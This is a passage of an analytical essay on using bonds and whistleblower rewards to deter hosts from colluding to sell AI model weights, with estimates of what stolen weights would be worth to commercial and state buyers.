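Kelkar and colleagues assume that every host wants only money and acts for itself. A different line of work began with private information retrieval, in which a customer looks up a record in a database held by several servers without any one of them learning which record it was. Servers that share the queries they received can find out. *More is Merrier* (Gong, Henry and colleagues, 2022) studies how to deter such collusion without assuming that the servers are honest. In 2025 Tiantian Gong, Aniket Kate, Hemanta Maji and Hai Nguyen extended the approach to verifiable secret sharing, which lets hosts check that the dealer gave them consistent shares.

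In both designs some hosts are malicious, meaning that they collude whatever it costs them. A host that a foreign government controls fits this description. According to Gong, who compared these designs with *Breaking Omertà*, payments can deter the remaining hosts if each acts for itself and the number of malicious ones is limited. If one host in a 2-of-3 scheme is malicious, the buyer has to win over only one other and can offer it the whole theft price instead of half, so that host's deposit has to be about twice as large.

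The result is much weaker if hosts form what Gong calls a strong coalition, whose members trust each other and never harm one another, so no payment makes a member inform on the rest. The mechanisms can then only limit the coalition's size, and they can do so only for exclusive secrets, which are worth less to each holder as more parties learn them. Weights are partly exclusive in this sense, since two firms selling the same stolen model would undercut each other. But limiting the coalition's size gives no protection once it includes k hosts, and k may be two or three in a small hosting arrangement.

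### Colluders who take deposits from one another

Colluders who don't trust each other can each deposit money in a shared contract before pooling their shares, and the contract destroys the money if anyone reports the collusion. Kelkar and colleagues call this smart collusion. Other researchers have proposed two defenses. *Proof of Diligence* (2024), on the services that check transactions for blockchains, proposes compensating the informer for the deposit it loses to its partners. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes hiding the informer's identity so that its partners can't punish it.

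Hiding the informer doesn't help if the colluders' contract punishes everyone after a report. In the two-host game, suppose each host also puts $510 million into that contract and loses it if anyone reports. A host that reports alone now gets $1,010 million minus $510 million, which is no better than staying silent. Kelkar and colleagues prove that no whistleblower scheme is secure against colluders with unlimited money. If n hosts each deposit D with the developer, a side deposit of (n − 1) × D from each colluder is always enough to keep them silent, even when the proof identifies every colluder.

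Colluders can also let the report happen and share the reward. Host 1 agrees to report and pay host 2 $11 million, and puts $11 million in the side contract as security. Host 1 collects both deposits and comes out $999 million ahead. Host 2 loses its $510 million deposit but receives $500 million from the buyer and $11 million from host 1, leaving it $1 million ahead. Together they recover both deposits and keep the buyer's entire $1 billion.

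This is why the margin above each host's gain matters. Suppose each colluder gains v and each host deposits v + γ, where γ is the margin. The main positive theorem is that no side contract can defeat the scheme if it takes at most (k − 1) × γ from each colluder. In the example, γ is $10 million and k is two, so the scheme withstands side deposits of up to $10 million per colluder. Kelkar and colleagues show that no other scheme with the same deposit does better when only one colluder holds the proof.

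In the paper's example with 1,000 hosts, an extra $1,000 from each host defeats side deposits of almost $1 million each, but far fewer companies host model weights. The next table keeps the $1 billion theft price and shows the bond per host under the plain formula with its one-in-four chance of loss, with a reward against colluders who have no side contract, and with a reward against colluders who can each put up $1 billion in side deposits.

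| Threshold (k) | Plain bond | Reward, no side contract | Reward, $1 billion side deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 billion | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| 3 | $1.33 billion | $333 million | $833 million |
| 5 | $800 million | $200 million | $450 million |
| 100 | $40 million | $10 million | $20 million |

With a threshold of two, most of the saving disappears, and all of it does if each host can deposit $1.5 billion. A host that could post a $2 billion bond with the developer could perhaps raise that much again. But hosts that had to borrow for the bond might find no lender for a second deposit meant to enforce a criminal agreement. Kelkar and colleagues similarly point out that any lender with too little collateral would bear the risk itself.

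Long lock-ups also help the developer. Colluders must keep their side deposits locked for as long as a report can still earn the reward, because otherwise each would wait to get its money back and then report. Kelkar and colleagues' only unconditional guarantee relies on this. It covers a customer who pays hosts for one secret, off-the-record service when the hosts leave their own deposits in place indefinitely. The customer would have to leave a deposit with them forever, which a one-time customer is unlikely to do. The guarantee doesn't cover hosts that pool shares, because they are not one-time customers, but a long tail lock-up still makes it more expensive for them to stay silent.

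### Storing a model and running it

These theorems concern secrets in general, but weights are unusually large and hosts need to use them every day. Size is the easier problem, because the developer can encrypt the terabyte file with a 32-byte key, give every host the encrypted file, and split only the key with the snitching scheme. Hosts that pool their shares of the key leave a proof, as they would with any other short secret.

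In the simplest whistleblower scheme for cryptocurrency wallets, showing the secret key proves collusion, because nobody is supposed to know it. Kelkar and colleagues point out that this fails if the customer keeps a copy of the key, because the customer could pass it to one host, let that host claim the reward and split the money. They leave this case to future work. A developer always keeps a copy of its own model, so it would need the stronger proofs of the snitching scheme, which it cannot forge against an honest host. It would also need terms under which only the hosts named in a proof forfeit their bonds.

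Running the model is a much harder problem. Hosts that serve customers compute on their shares all day without reconstructing the weights. Snitching shares rule this out by design, because any joint computation that reveals something about the secret has to leave a proof. Kelkar and colleagues note that a committee holding a signing key in this form can't sign anything jointly without some member learning the key. If hosts held a model's weights this way, one of them would have to learn the weights before the group could answer any question, and that host could sell the weights.

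The proofs therefore suit a backup copy or a model held in reserve. Hosts that run a model on ordinary shares can pool those shares without leaving a cryptographic trace. They could also keep the weights split and secretly answer a buyer's questions, which would let the buyer distil the model. Kelkar and colleagues have a way to catch secret answers, in which a customer proves that it holds a valid answer missing from a public log. But the answer has to carry its own proof of validity, as a digital signature does. Text from a language model has no such proof, and colluding hosts would have no reason to add one.

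### A buyer who assembles the weights

Even for stored weights, the buyer can choose who ends up with the proof. Dziembowski and colleagues prove only that somebody in the collusion can report, and they give the example of colluders who send all their data to a fixed leader. Only the leader can then produce a proof. If the leader is the buyer, each host sends its share of the key to the buyer's computers, which may be disconnected from any network, and the hosts keep nothing that incriminates anyone else. The buyer could still claim the reward, but a state that wanted the weights has little reason to. Kelkar and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires at least one depositor to hold a proof.

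One of the buyer's own staff might still report. Rewards of hundreds of millions of dollars, paid anonymously in cryptocurrency, could tempt an official with access to the evidence. A developer could reasonably hope for this but has no way to estimate how likely it is.

A state can also use its own money to buy the hosts' silence. The model of Kelkar and colleagues gives every colluder the same gain and requires the side contract to pay for itself, but neither condition binds a wealthy buyer. Buying silence outright is the more expensive approach, because in the two-host game a host that reports alone gains its partner's $510 million deposit. The buyer would have to promise each host at least that much, or $1.02 billion in total.

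The buyer can pay less by letting one host report. It promises host 2 a payment of $511 million if exactly one report arrives, and gives host 1 nothing. Host 1 reports and gains $510 million from the forfeited deposits. Host 2 loses its deposit but receives the buyer's payment, so it has no reason to report too. The buyer gets the weights for $511 million, about half of what it was willing to pay. To raise the price to $1 billion, each host's deposit has to be about $1 billion, or in general V/(k − 1), where V is the theft price. That is still half the plain bond in this case. The report makes the theft public, which costs the hosts their franchise value and may embarrass the buyer, so the arrangement suits hosts with little business to lose and a state that doesn't mind being suspected.

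### Colluders who need no contract

A reward for informing is weakest when the hosts trust one another. Two subsidiaries of one group, or two companies that answer to the same government, would not inform on each other. Wang, Ren and Song, in *Smart Reputation-Based Counter-Collusion Contracts for Cloud Verification*, argue that cloud companies also come to trust each other by working together over many rounds, which makes existing deposit schemes ineffective. Companies hosting shares of the same model would also work together constantly.

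Against such hosts, a reward equal to all the forfeited money is worse than no reward, because they can report themselves through an anonymous account, recover both deposits and share them, however large the deposits were. The developer can prevent this by holding back part of the forfeited money. With plain bonds of $2 billion each, the reward can be at most $3 billion, which leaves the pair $1 billion worse off if they report themselves and so cancels the buyer's payment. At that reward, a lone informer would still gain $1 billion by reporting. The reward then adds protection against hosts that distrust each other, but the bonds must still be as large as the plain formula requires.

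Even without a buyer, two administrators at different hosts could pool their shares, submit the proof anonymously and collect a reward that comes out of their employers' money. This fraud can't arise in the models, where each host is a single player who pays its own forfeit. A developer could pay rewards only to the host companies, but then an honest employee who discovered a theft would have much less reason to report it.

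## Training costs and revenue per model in company accounts

The bond formulas are proportional to the theft price, V, which the worked cases assumed was $1 billion. Nobody openly sells frontier weights, so a better figure has to come from indirect evidence. A commercial buyer would pay no more than the weights could earn, and no more than it would cost to get an equally good model elsewhere in time. Company accounts now give rough figures for both limits, though a state may want the weights for purposes that bring in no revenue.

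Training costs matter because they indicate what a buyer would have to spend to recreate the model. The developer's spending doesn't matter in itself, since a buyer would pay nothing for weights that had cost billions if a free model of equal quality appeared.

### The final training run

The final training run is the long computation that produces the weights a developer releases. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs and finances of AI, has published several methods for estimating its cost. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) mainly multiplied the number of chips by the hours they ran and the value a chip loses per hour, added 23% for networking equipment, and then added the cost of electricity. Across 45 models, they found that the cost of the final run had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and they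 expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Pricing the same chip-hours at cloud rental rates gives a figure about twice as high on average, because many developers own their chips. The rental price is more relevant to V, since a buyer without its own data center would have to pay it. For four models, including GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues also included the cost of experiments and staff. Hardware then made up 47–67% of the total, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%.

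When the chip-hours are unknown, researchers work backwards from the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual multiplications and additions that a run performs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip's peak speed is the most operations it can do in a second, and its utilization is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. A training run of 10^25 FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chips, which peak at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, takes about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilization. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $22 million. Denain and Wu allowed for utilization of 15% to 35% in the main part of training and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Those two ranges alone mean this run could cost anywhere from $12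 million to $56 million.

The formula needs a FLOP count, but developers don't publish one for closed models released in 2026, and no outside estimates appear to be public. The nearest substitute is a count of chips and days for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model on 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing) for 90 to 120 days, or 216 million to 288 million chip-hours. At $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour, the run would have cost between $540 million and about $1 billion.

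Infobae doesn't say who made this estimate, and the arithmetic assumes that all the chips worked on the run for the whole period, but the result fits the trend that Cottier and colleagues found. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI's next model to need 400,000 GPUs, which would cost $2 billion to $4 billion at the same prices and duration.

### The research behind the run

A buyer who knew exactly how OpenAI trained Astra could repeat the run for under $1 billion. Learning how to do it costs much more. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

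That estimate covered one company for one year, so Denain and Wu tested it on two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research computing. They also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the FLOP in each final training run. Because developers pay for a model's research months before its release, Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released a quarter later.

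| Developer | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share is about 12%. Three companies are a small sample, but the pattern held even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others.

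If Astra's final run was also about a tenth of the research computing behind the model, that research computing cost $5.6 billion to $10.5 billion, or $7.8 billion at the midpoint. The true share may be lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research, Astra's run would be 2% to 4% of one year's research computing, although OpenAI trained other models in the same year.

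Staff and data are additional costs. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, about 60% of it on computing and 31% on staff. At the same proportions, the research behind Astra cost about $13 billion in total. A replacement might therefore cost from $0.75 billion, for a buyer who already has the training recipe, to $13 billion, for one who starts from nothing.

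Few buyers would start from nothing. A developer behind the frontier can read what the leaders publish, study how their models behave, and skip experiments it knows will fail. Denain and Wu suggest that such companies would therefore spend a larger share of their research computing on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so Denain and Wu regard the evidence as inconclusive.

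### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's accounts provide a check on these estimates. The company had to publish its finances in a prospectus, known as an S-1, before it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that this spending rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of the year, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the $9 billion spent in the first half leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure.

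Most of the money doesn't go on serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divides the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026 as follows:

| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% at most |
| Free access to Claude | $0.64 billion at most | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion at least | 66% |

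If the split stayed the same, about $2.6 billion of the third quarter's spending served customers.

Anthropic would have spent about $570 million of the $5.93 billion on final runs at OpenAI's 2024 share of 9.6%, or $1.3 billion at MiniMax's 22.6%. These sums cover every model Anthropic trained in half a year, so a single run probably cost less. They also include some computing that its staff used for other work. Still, they are close to the estimate for Astra, which is based on entirely different information.

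The prospectus also helps show how reliable such outside estimates are. Before it appeared, Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its compute spending at $6.8 billion. The actual figures were $4.6 billion and $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI are based on similar reporting.

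### How replacement gets cheaper

A buyer can also wait for training to get cheaper. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI estimate that AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Better training methods also cut costs by reaching the same quality with fewer operations, though their pace is harder to measure. Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months up to 2023. The table below assumes that this has continued, and starts from a run that costs $750 million when the model comes out.

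| Time since release | Better chips only | Better chips and methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | $750 million | $750 million |
| 6 months | $610 million | $370 million |
| 1 year | $500 million | $180 million |
| 2 years | $340 million | $40 million |

The last column assumes that the buyer learns the better methods, but leading developers keep many of theirs secret. Rental prices may also fall more slowly than chips improve when chips are scarce. Anthropic says in its prospectus that demand for its models has consistently exceeded its computing capacity, and that compute bought at short notice usually costs more. Even so, replacing a year-old model probably costs much less than the original run. The price of using AI of a given quality is also falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology, according to an Epoch AI report summarized in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart 2026).

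Waiting does not help a buyer who wants to compete with the newest models. Astra's training run took three to four months, and GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for only four. A buyer who started an identical run on the day a model came out would finish around the time the developer released a successor. Replacement cost therefore limits the price of old weights, but the price of new weights depends mainly on what the buyer can earn before better models arrive.

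The bond formula somewhat overstates the bond needed to deter sales to commercial buyers, because it assumes that hosts sell on the last day of the covered period for the full theft price. If the weights are a year old by then, a competent buyer might pay no more than about $180 million for them. Hosts would get the best price soon after release, when the bond still has the longest time left to run. The overstatement disappears if the developer keeps sending the same hosts shares of newer models, because they then always hold shares of a recent one.

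### Revenue over a model's life

OpenAI doesn't report revenue by model, so Sevilla and colleagues counted all its revenue while GPT-5 was its flagship, from 7 August to 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out. OpenAI's monthly revenue passed $1 billion in July and was about $1.7 billion by the end of the year, so they assumed an average of close to $1.5 billion a month, or about $6 billion over the four months. Running the models cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that.

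Their revenue figures look sound. They used a 2025 total of $13.1 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites $13.07 billion from OpenAI's audited accounts, which it says the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. But the $6 billion includes sales of GPT-4o and other older models, so it overstates the revenue from GPT-5's weights.

More recent figures are much larger. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $5.65 billion a month. In the first half of the year, it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but one of two unnamed sources told Reuters in October that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises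 USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Axios, also citing unnamed sources, had put the figure near $70 billion in September. The lower number is safer because it was reported with a projection of $70 billion for the end of the year.

A model's earnings are its monthly revenue multiplied by its months in service and the margin. The table uses GPT-5's four months in service for all three cases, and GPT-5's margin for OpenAI's later revenue.

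| | GPT-5, late 2025 | OpenAI, October 2026 | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per month | $1.5 billion | $4.2 billion | $5.65 billion |
| Months in service | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Revenue over that time | $6 billion | $16.7 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Margin | 30% | 30% | 66% |
| Earnings | $2 billion | $5 billion | $15 billion |

Free users explain much of the difference in margin. Sevilla and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on serving paying customers in 2025 and nearly as much on serving free users. Its margin on paying customers alone would have been about 66%. A thief could refuse free users, so the higher margin better indicates what stolen weights could earn.

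Four months may be too long for some models. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, about two months after Opus 5. But customers don't all switch immediately to a successor, and developers often keep selling the older model. Anthropic's revenue also comes from several models at once, so the $15 billion is an upper limit on what any one set of weights earned.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described each model as a business of its own. In his illustration, quoted by Dubach in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a model that costs $100 million to train brings in $200 million the following year, but the company as a whole loses money because it is already training a model that costs ten times as much. GPT-5 did worse than the model in this example. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before its launch, and Sevilla and colleagues conclude that the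 model's $2 billion gross profit didn't recover that spending. Anthropic has come closer to covering its research spending. After paying for research, it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

### What a thief could earn

A thief would get far less than $15 billion from the weights, because they wouldn't also get Anthropic's brand, applications or next model. Investors valued the whole company at about $1.3 trillion on its first day of trading, and the current weights account for a small part of that value.

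The thief would need chips to run the model, but perhaps only a small fraction of what a frontier lab has. Anthropic spent 14.6 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, serving a tenth of its customers' usage for four months would cost about $330 million. At $3 per chip-hour, that would rent about 38,000 chips running continuously for the four months. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Even a buyer under American export controls might find enough chips. Stewart mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of AI chips to China through Malaysia, which would be about 75,000 chips at $40,000 each.

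Those 38,000 chips would be enough only if the thief ran the model as efficiently as Anthropic does, which is optimistic for someone without the engineers who built the software around the weights. Even if the thief needed twice as many chips, the computing would cost less than a third of what Anthropic charges for the same work.

Finding customers would be harder for a thief. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and about 250 who spent at least $10 million. Companies that spend this much ask suppliers where their products come from, and most would not risk a lawsuit to save money on AI. More than half of the customers spending at least $100,000 also used at least one of Anthropic's own applications, which a thief would have to replace. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, notes that many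 customers have no long-term contract. That makes it easier for them to switch to a thief's service, but also to OpenAI or Google.

A thief would therefore do better in markets that the American developers don't reach. China is a rough guide to the size of those markets. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. At the latest figures, that would be about $12 billion a year, or an average of $2 billion each. These companies have their own models, staff and customers, so a newcomer with stolen weights would struggle to match them quickly. But their models are weaker than the best American ones, so a stolen model could attract customers who won't pay for what is available now.

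The price matters as much as the number of customers. A thief has to charge less than the developer to win business, and some costs don't shrink with the price. Let R be the developer's revenue while the stolen model is still competitive, a the share of the developer's usage that the thief captures, and d the thief's price as a fraction of the developer's. Suppose that serving customers costs the thief as much as it costs Anthropic, and that partner fees and marketing take 19% of its revenue, as they do at Anthropic. The thief's profit before it pays the hosts is then

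V = R × a × (0.81 × d − 0.146)

If d is below 0.18, the thief loses money on every sale. d could easily fall that low if the hosts sold copies to two buyers who undercut each other, or if one buyer published the weights. To make the most money, the hosts would have to promise exclusivity, but no buyer could be sure they had kept the promise.

A buyer of stolen weights doesn't need customers if it uses the model in its own business. Five unnamed customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. They averaged about $1.7 billion each. Such a customer could save about $630 million over four months by running its own copy of the weights, after paying for the computing. A public company would be very unlikely to try this, since the sudden drop in its spending would be hard to explain to Anthropic. But a large company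 in a country where Anthropic can't easily sue might value the weights at a similar amount if it would otherwise have to pay for access.

### Low, central and high estimates of the theft price

The three estimates below use Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue because it comes from a filing and is the largest reliable figure available. The coalition bond calculation uses the earlier worked case's assumption that colluding hosts have a one-in-four chance of forfeiting their bonds.

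| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's usage captured (a) | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Price relative to Anthropic's (d) | One third | One half | Three quarters |
| Months before better models arrive | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Chips needed | 19,000 | 38,000 | 75,000 |
| Theft price (V) | $140 million | $590 million | $3.1 billion |
| Coalition bond | $560 million | $2.3 billion | $12.5 billion |

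The low estimate is for a buyer with modest computing capacity that sells cheaply to customers who don't ask where the model came from. It is close to the $180 million that a capable developer might have to spend on an equivalent model a year later. A buyer that could wait a year wouldn't pay much more than that, even with better customers.

In the central estimate, the thief's sales are about $3.4 billion a year. That is more than the average for the six Chinese companies, so the buyer would probably have to be an established company. The central estimate itself is also slightly below the $750 million midpoint for Astra's final run. This is partly a coincidence, but it means a buyer that knew how to train such a model would have little reason to pay more for the weights unless it needed them at once.

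The high estimate requires sales of about $10 billion a year, nearly as much as all six Chinese companies earn together. One large company with its own data centers might reach that in a market closed to American developers, or several buyers might reach it in separate markets. Companies of that size are also the most able to train a good model themselves, so they are less likely to need stolen weights. The high estimate is better read as an upper limit on the weights' commercial value than as a likely price.

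All three estimates leave out the risk of getting caught. If the buyer thinks there is an even chance that a court or government will shut the service down halfway through, it can expect only three quarters of the profit and should offer the hosts correspondingly less. The estimates also leave out what a rival developer could gain by using the weights as the starting point for its next model, which could save it part of the roughly $13 billion that the research would cost. This saving is hard to estimate because weights reveal how a model is built, but not the data or training methods that produced it. For a developer close behind the leaders, it could be worth more than the sales.

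The central estimate is about 4% of the $15 billion that Anthropic earns from its models in four months. So with a commercial buyer, a bond large enough to deter the theft could be far smaller than the developer's loss if the weights became public.

The estimates will also go out of date quickly because V is proportional to the developer's revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026, before growth slowed in the third, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). The same assumptions would have given a central theft price of about $160 million for the first quarter. A bond set at the start of 2026 would have been less than a third of the size needed by the end of the year, so the contract would have to let the developer raise the bond with each new model.

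## What stolen weights would be worth to a state

A government that wants a model for its own agencies doesn't need customers, so it might pay more than the commercial estimate of about $590 million. No public record shows a state buying model weights, so the evidence is again indirect. It covers how many months a theft would save, what states spend on large hacking operations, what buyers paid in past espionage cases, and how much public money governments have committed to AI.

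The months saved and the public funds give some idea of what the weights are worth to a state, and hacking budgets show roughly what it would cost to get them another way. The espionage cases mostly show how little a thief may have to pay for something valuable.

### Months gained

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article arguing for sanctions on Chinese developers. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, provides a rough check using Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The best American model scored about 142 in January 2025, and the best Chinese one scored about three points less. By November 2025 the gap was about nine points. In a later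 comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 158.

Points can be converted into months if the frontier moves at a steady pace. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so the American frontier rose 24 points in 20 months, or 1.2 points a month. At that pace, the five points between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 equal about four months. If Kimi K3 was still the best Chinese model when Astra came out, the gap was then eight points, or nearly seven months. On cyber tests, Epoch AI finds that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months. Seven months is therefore a fair estimate of the current gap, although it was under three months in early 2025.

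A month is harder to price because few Chinese developers publish their research spending, and the published figures are old. Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in the year to June 2025, or $18 million a month. OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, or $1.25 billion a month. An October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at 74% and China's at 14%, about a fifth as much. A Chinese effort scaled down from OpenAI's by that ratio would cost about $240 million a month.

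| Spending that the theft would replace | Per month | Seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's research computing, 2024–25 | $18 million | $130 million |
| A fifth of OpenAI's research and development, 2025 | $240 million | $1.7 billion |
| All of OpenAI's research and development, 2025 | $1.25 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Alibaba's planned investment in cloud computing and AI | $1.5 billion | $10 billion |

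The last row comes from Alibaba's promise in February 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years. That figure is too high because much of the money pays for serving customers. The Z.ai figure is too low because it covers one company, leaves out staff and predates a large rise in spending across the industry. The $1.7 billion estimate is the most useful of the four, but it depends on research spending being proportional to the chips a country has.

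The $1.7 billion figure may be too high or too low. A state that steals a model still has to pay for research on the next one, so the theft wouldn't save it the full seven months of spending. But Chinese developers have been spending for years and are still behind. Seven months of their budget only keeps the gap from growing, and closing it might cost far more or be impossible with the chips they have. A government that thinks the lead itself matters could rationally pay more than $1.7 billion.

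### What states spend on break-ins

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five tiers by the resources behind a single operation. Nevo and colleagues worked with security experts to set the tiers as thresholds along a continuous scale, so the budget given for each tier is part of its definition and does not come from records of actual operations.

| Tier | Typical attacker | People | Duration | Budget, up to |
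|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state group, standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Strongest states, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

Tier 3 also includes insiders, who have less money but already have access. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a newer RAND report on protecting research methods, uses the same tiers.

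The budgets cover only the operation. A tier 5 team also relies on infrastructure and access that its government has built up over decades. That investment doesn't affect the choice between hacking a developer and paying the developer's hosts, because the government has already made it.

If the developer's own computers can withstand a tier 4 operation but not a tier 5 one, a state that wants the weights can either spend up to $1 billion on hacking the developer or pay the hosts. If the hacking operation has an even chance of failing, the state would have to budget about $2 billion for each success, so it might pay the hosts somewhat more than $1 billion. But if a tier 4 operation is enough, hacking costs about $10 million, and a sensible state would offer the hosts little more than that. With a one-in-four chance of forfeiture, the coalition bond then falls from $4 billion to $40 million.

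Few governments could pay for a tier 5 operation, so a theft price of $1 billion is realistic only for a handful of buyers. Nevo and colleagues cite an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. A $1 billion operation spread over three years would take 40% to 80% of that each year. The US Department of Defense had at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and the same operation would have taken about 9% of it.

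RAND's experts also rated how likely bribery is to help an attacker get closer to the weights. At an average technology company with basic security, they put the chance at 60–80% for tiers 3 and 4 and above 80% for tier 5. So in their view an operation with $1 million can probably find someone to bribe, though it may need several other steps to complete the theft.

### What buyers paid in espionage cases

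The best-documented case concerns wind turbines. American Superconductor, now AMSC, sold software and equipment that regulate the flow of electricity from turbines to the grid. Its customer Sinovel, a Chinese turbine maker, recruited Dejan Karabasevic, a department head at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. In March 2011 he secretly downloaded the source code. Power Magazine reported that his Sinovel contract would have paid him $1.7 million over six years. This roughly doubled his salary, according to the summary of the American indictment in GBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018).

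Estimates of what the code was worth differ by a factor of about a hundred.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $1.7 million | Contract offered to the insider |
| At least €6 million | Damage to the subsidiary, in the Austrian indictment |
| $57.5 million | Settlement between Sinovel and AMSC |
| More than $550 million | AMSC's loss, as the American court found |
| More than $800 million | What Sinovel owed AMSC or had agreed to buy |

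Greentech Media's *AMSC Employee Pleads Guilty to Passing Code to Sinovel* gives the Austrian figure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group* (2018) gives the settlement and the court's finding. The last figure is the sum of more than $100 million for goods AMSC had already delivered and more than $700 million in future orders. Both amounts come from the department's 2013 announcement of the charges, *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin with Theft*.

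The $800 million in orders comes closest to what the stolen code was worth to Sinovel, but it is an overestimate because the orders also covered equipment, which Sinovel still had to make or buy elsewhere. The $550 million measures the victim's loss. The $1.7 million reflects what one employee could have earned elsewhere and is almost no guide to the value of the code.

If model weights follow the same pattern, a state might value them at hundreds of millions of dollars and get a share of them from a system administrator for about $2 million.

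Sinovel was a company acting for its own profit. The closest case involving a buyer owned outright by a state is the one over designs from Micron, the American memory-chip maker. In 2018 American prosecutors charged the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC and Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company, with conspiring to steal the designs, which the prosecutors valued at up to $8.75 billion. UMC pleaded guilty to a reduced charge in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. A federal judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024. Neither outcome confirmed the prosecutors' valuation.

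The Micron figure is also a poor guide to the price of weights, even if it was right for memory chips. A chip design can stay profitable through years of production, whereas a set of weights loses most of its advantage when rivals catch up. A developer that wants a large bond could cite the figure to show how high American officials will go in valuing a stolen technology, but a buyer has no reason to accept it.

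### Public money for AI

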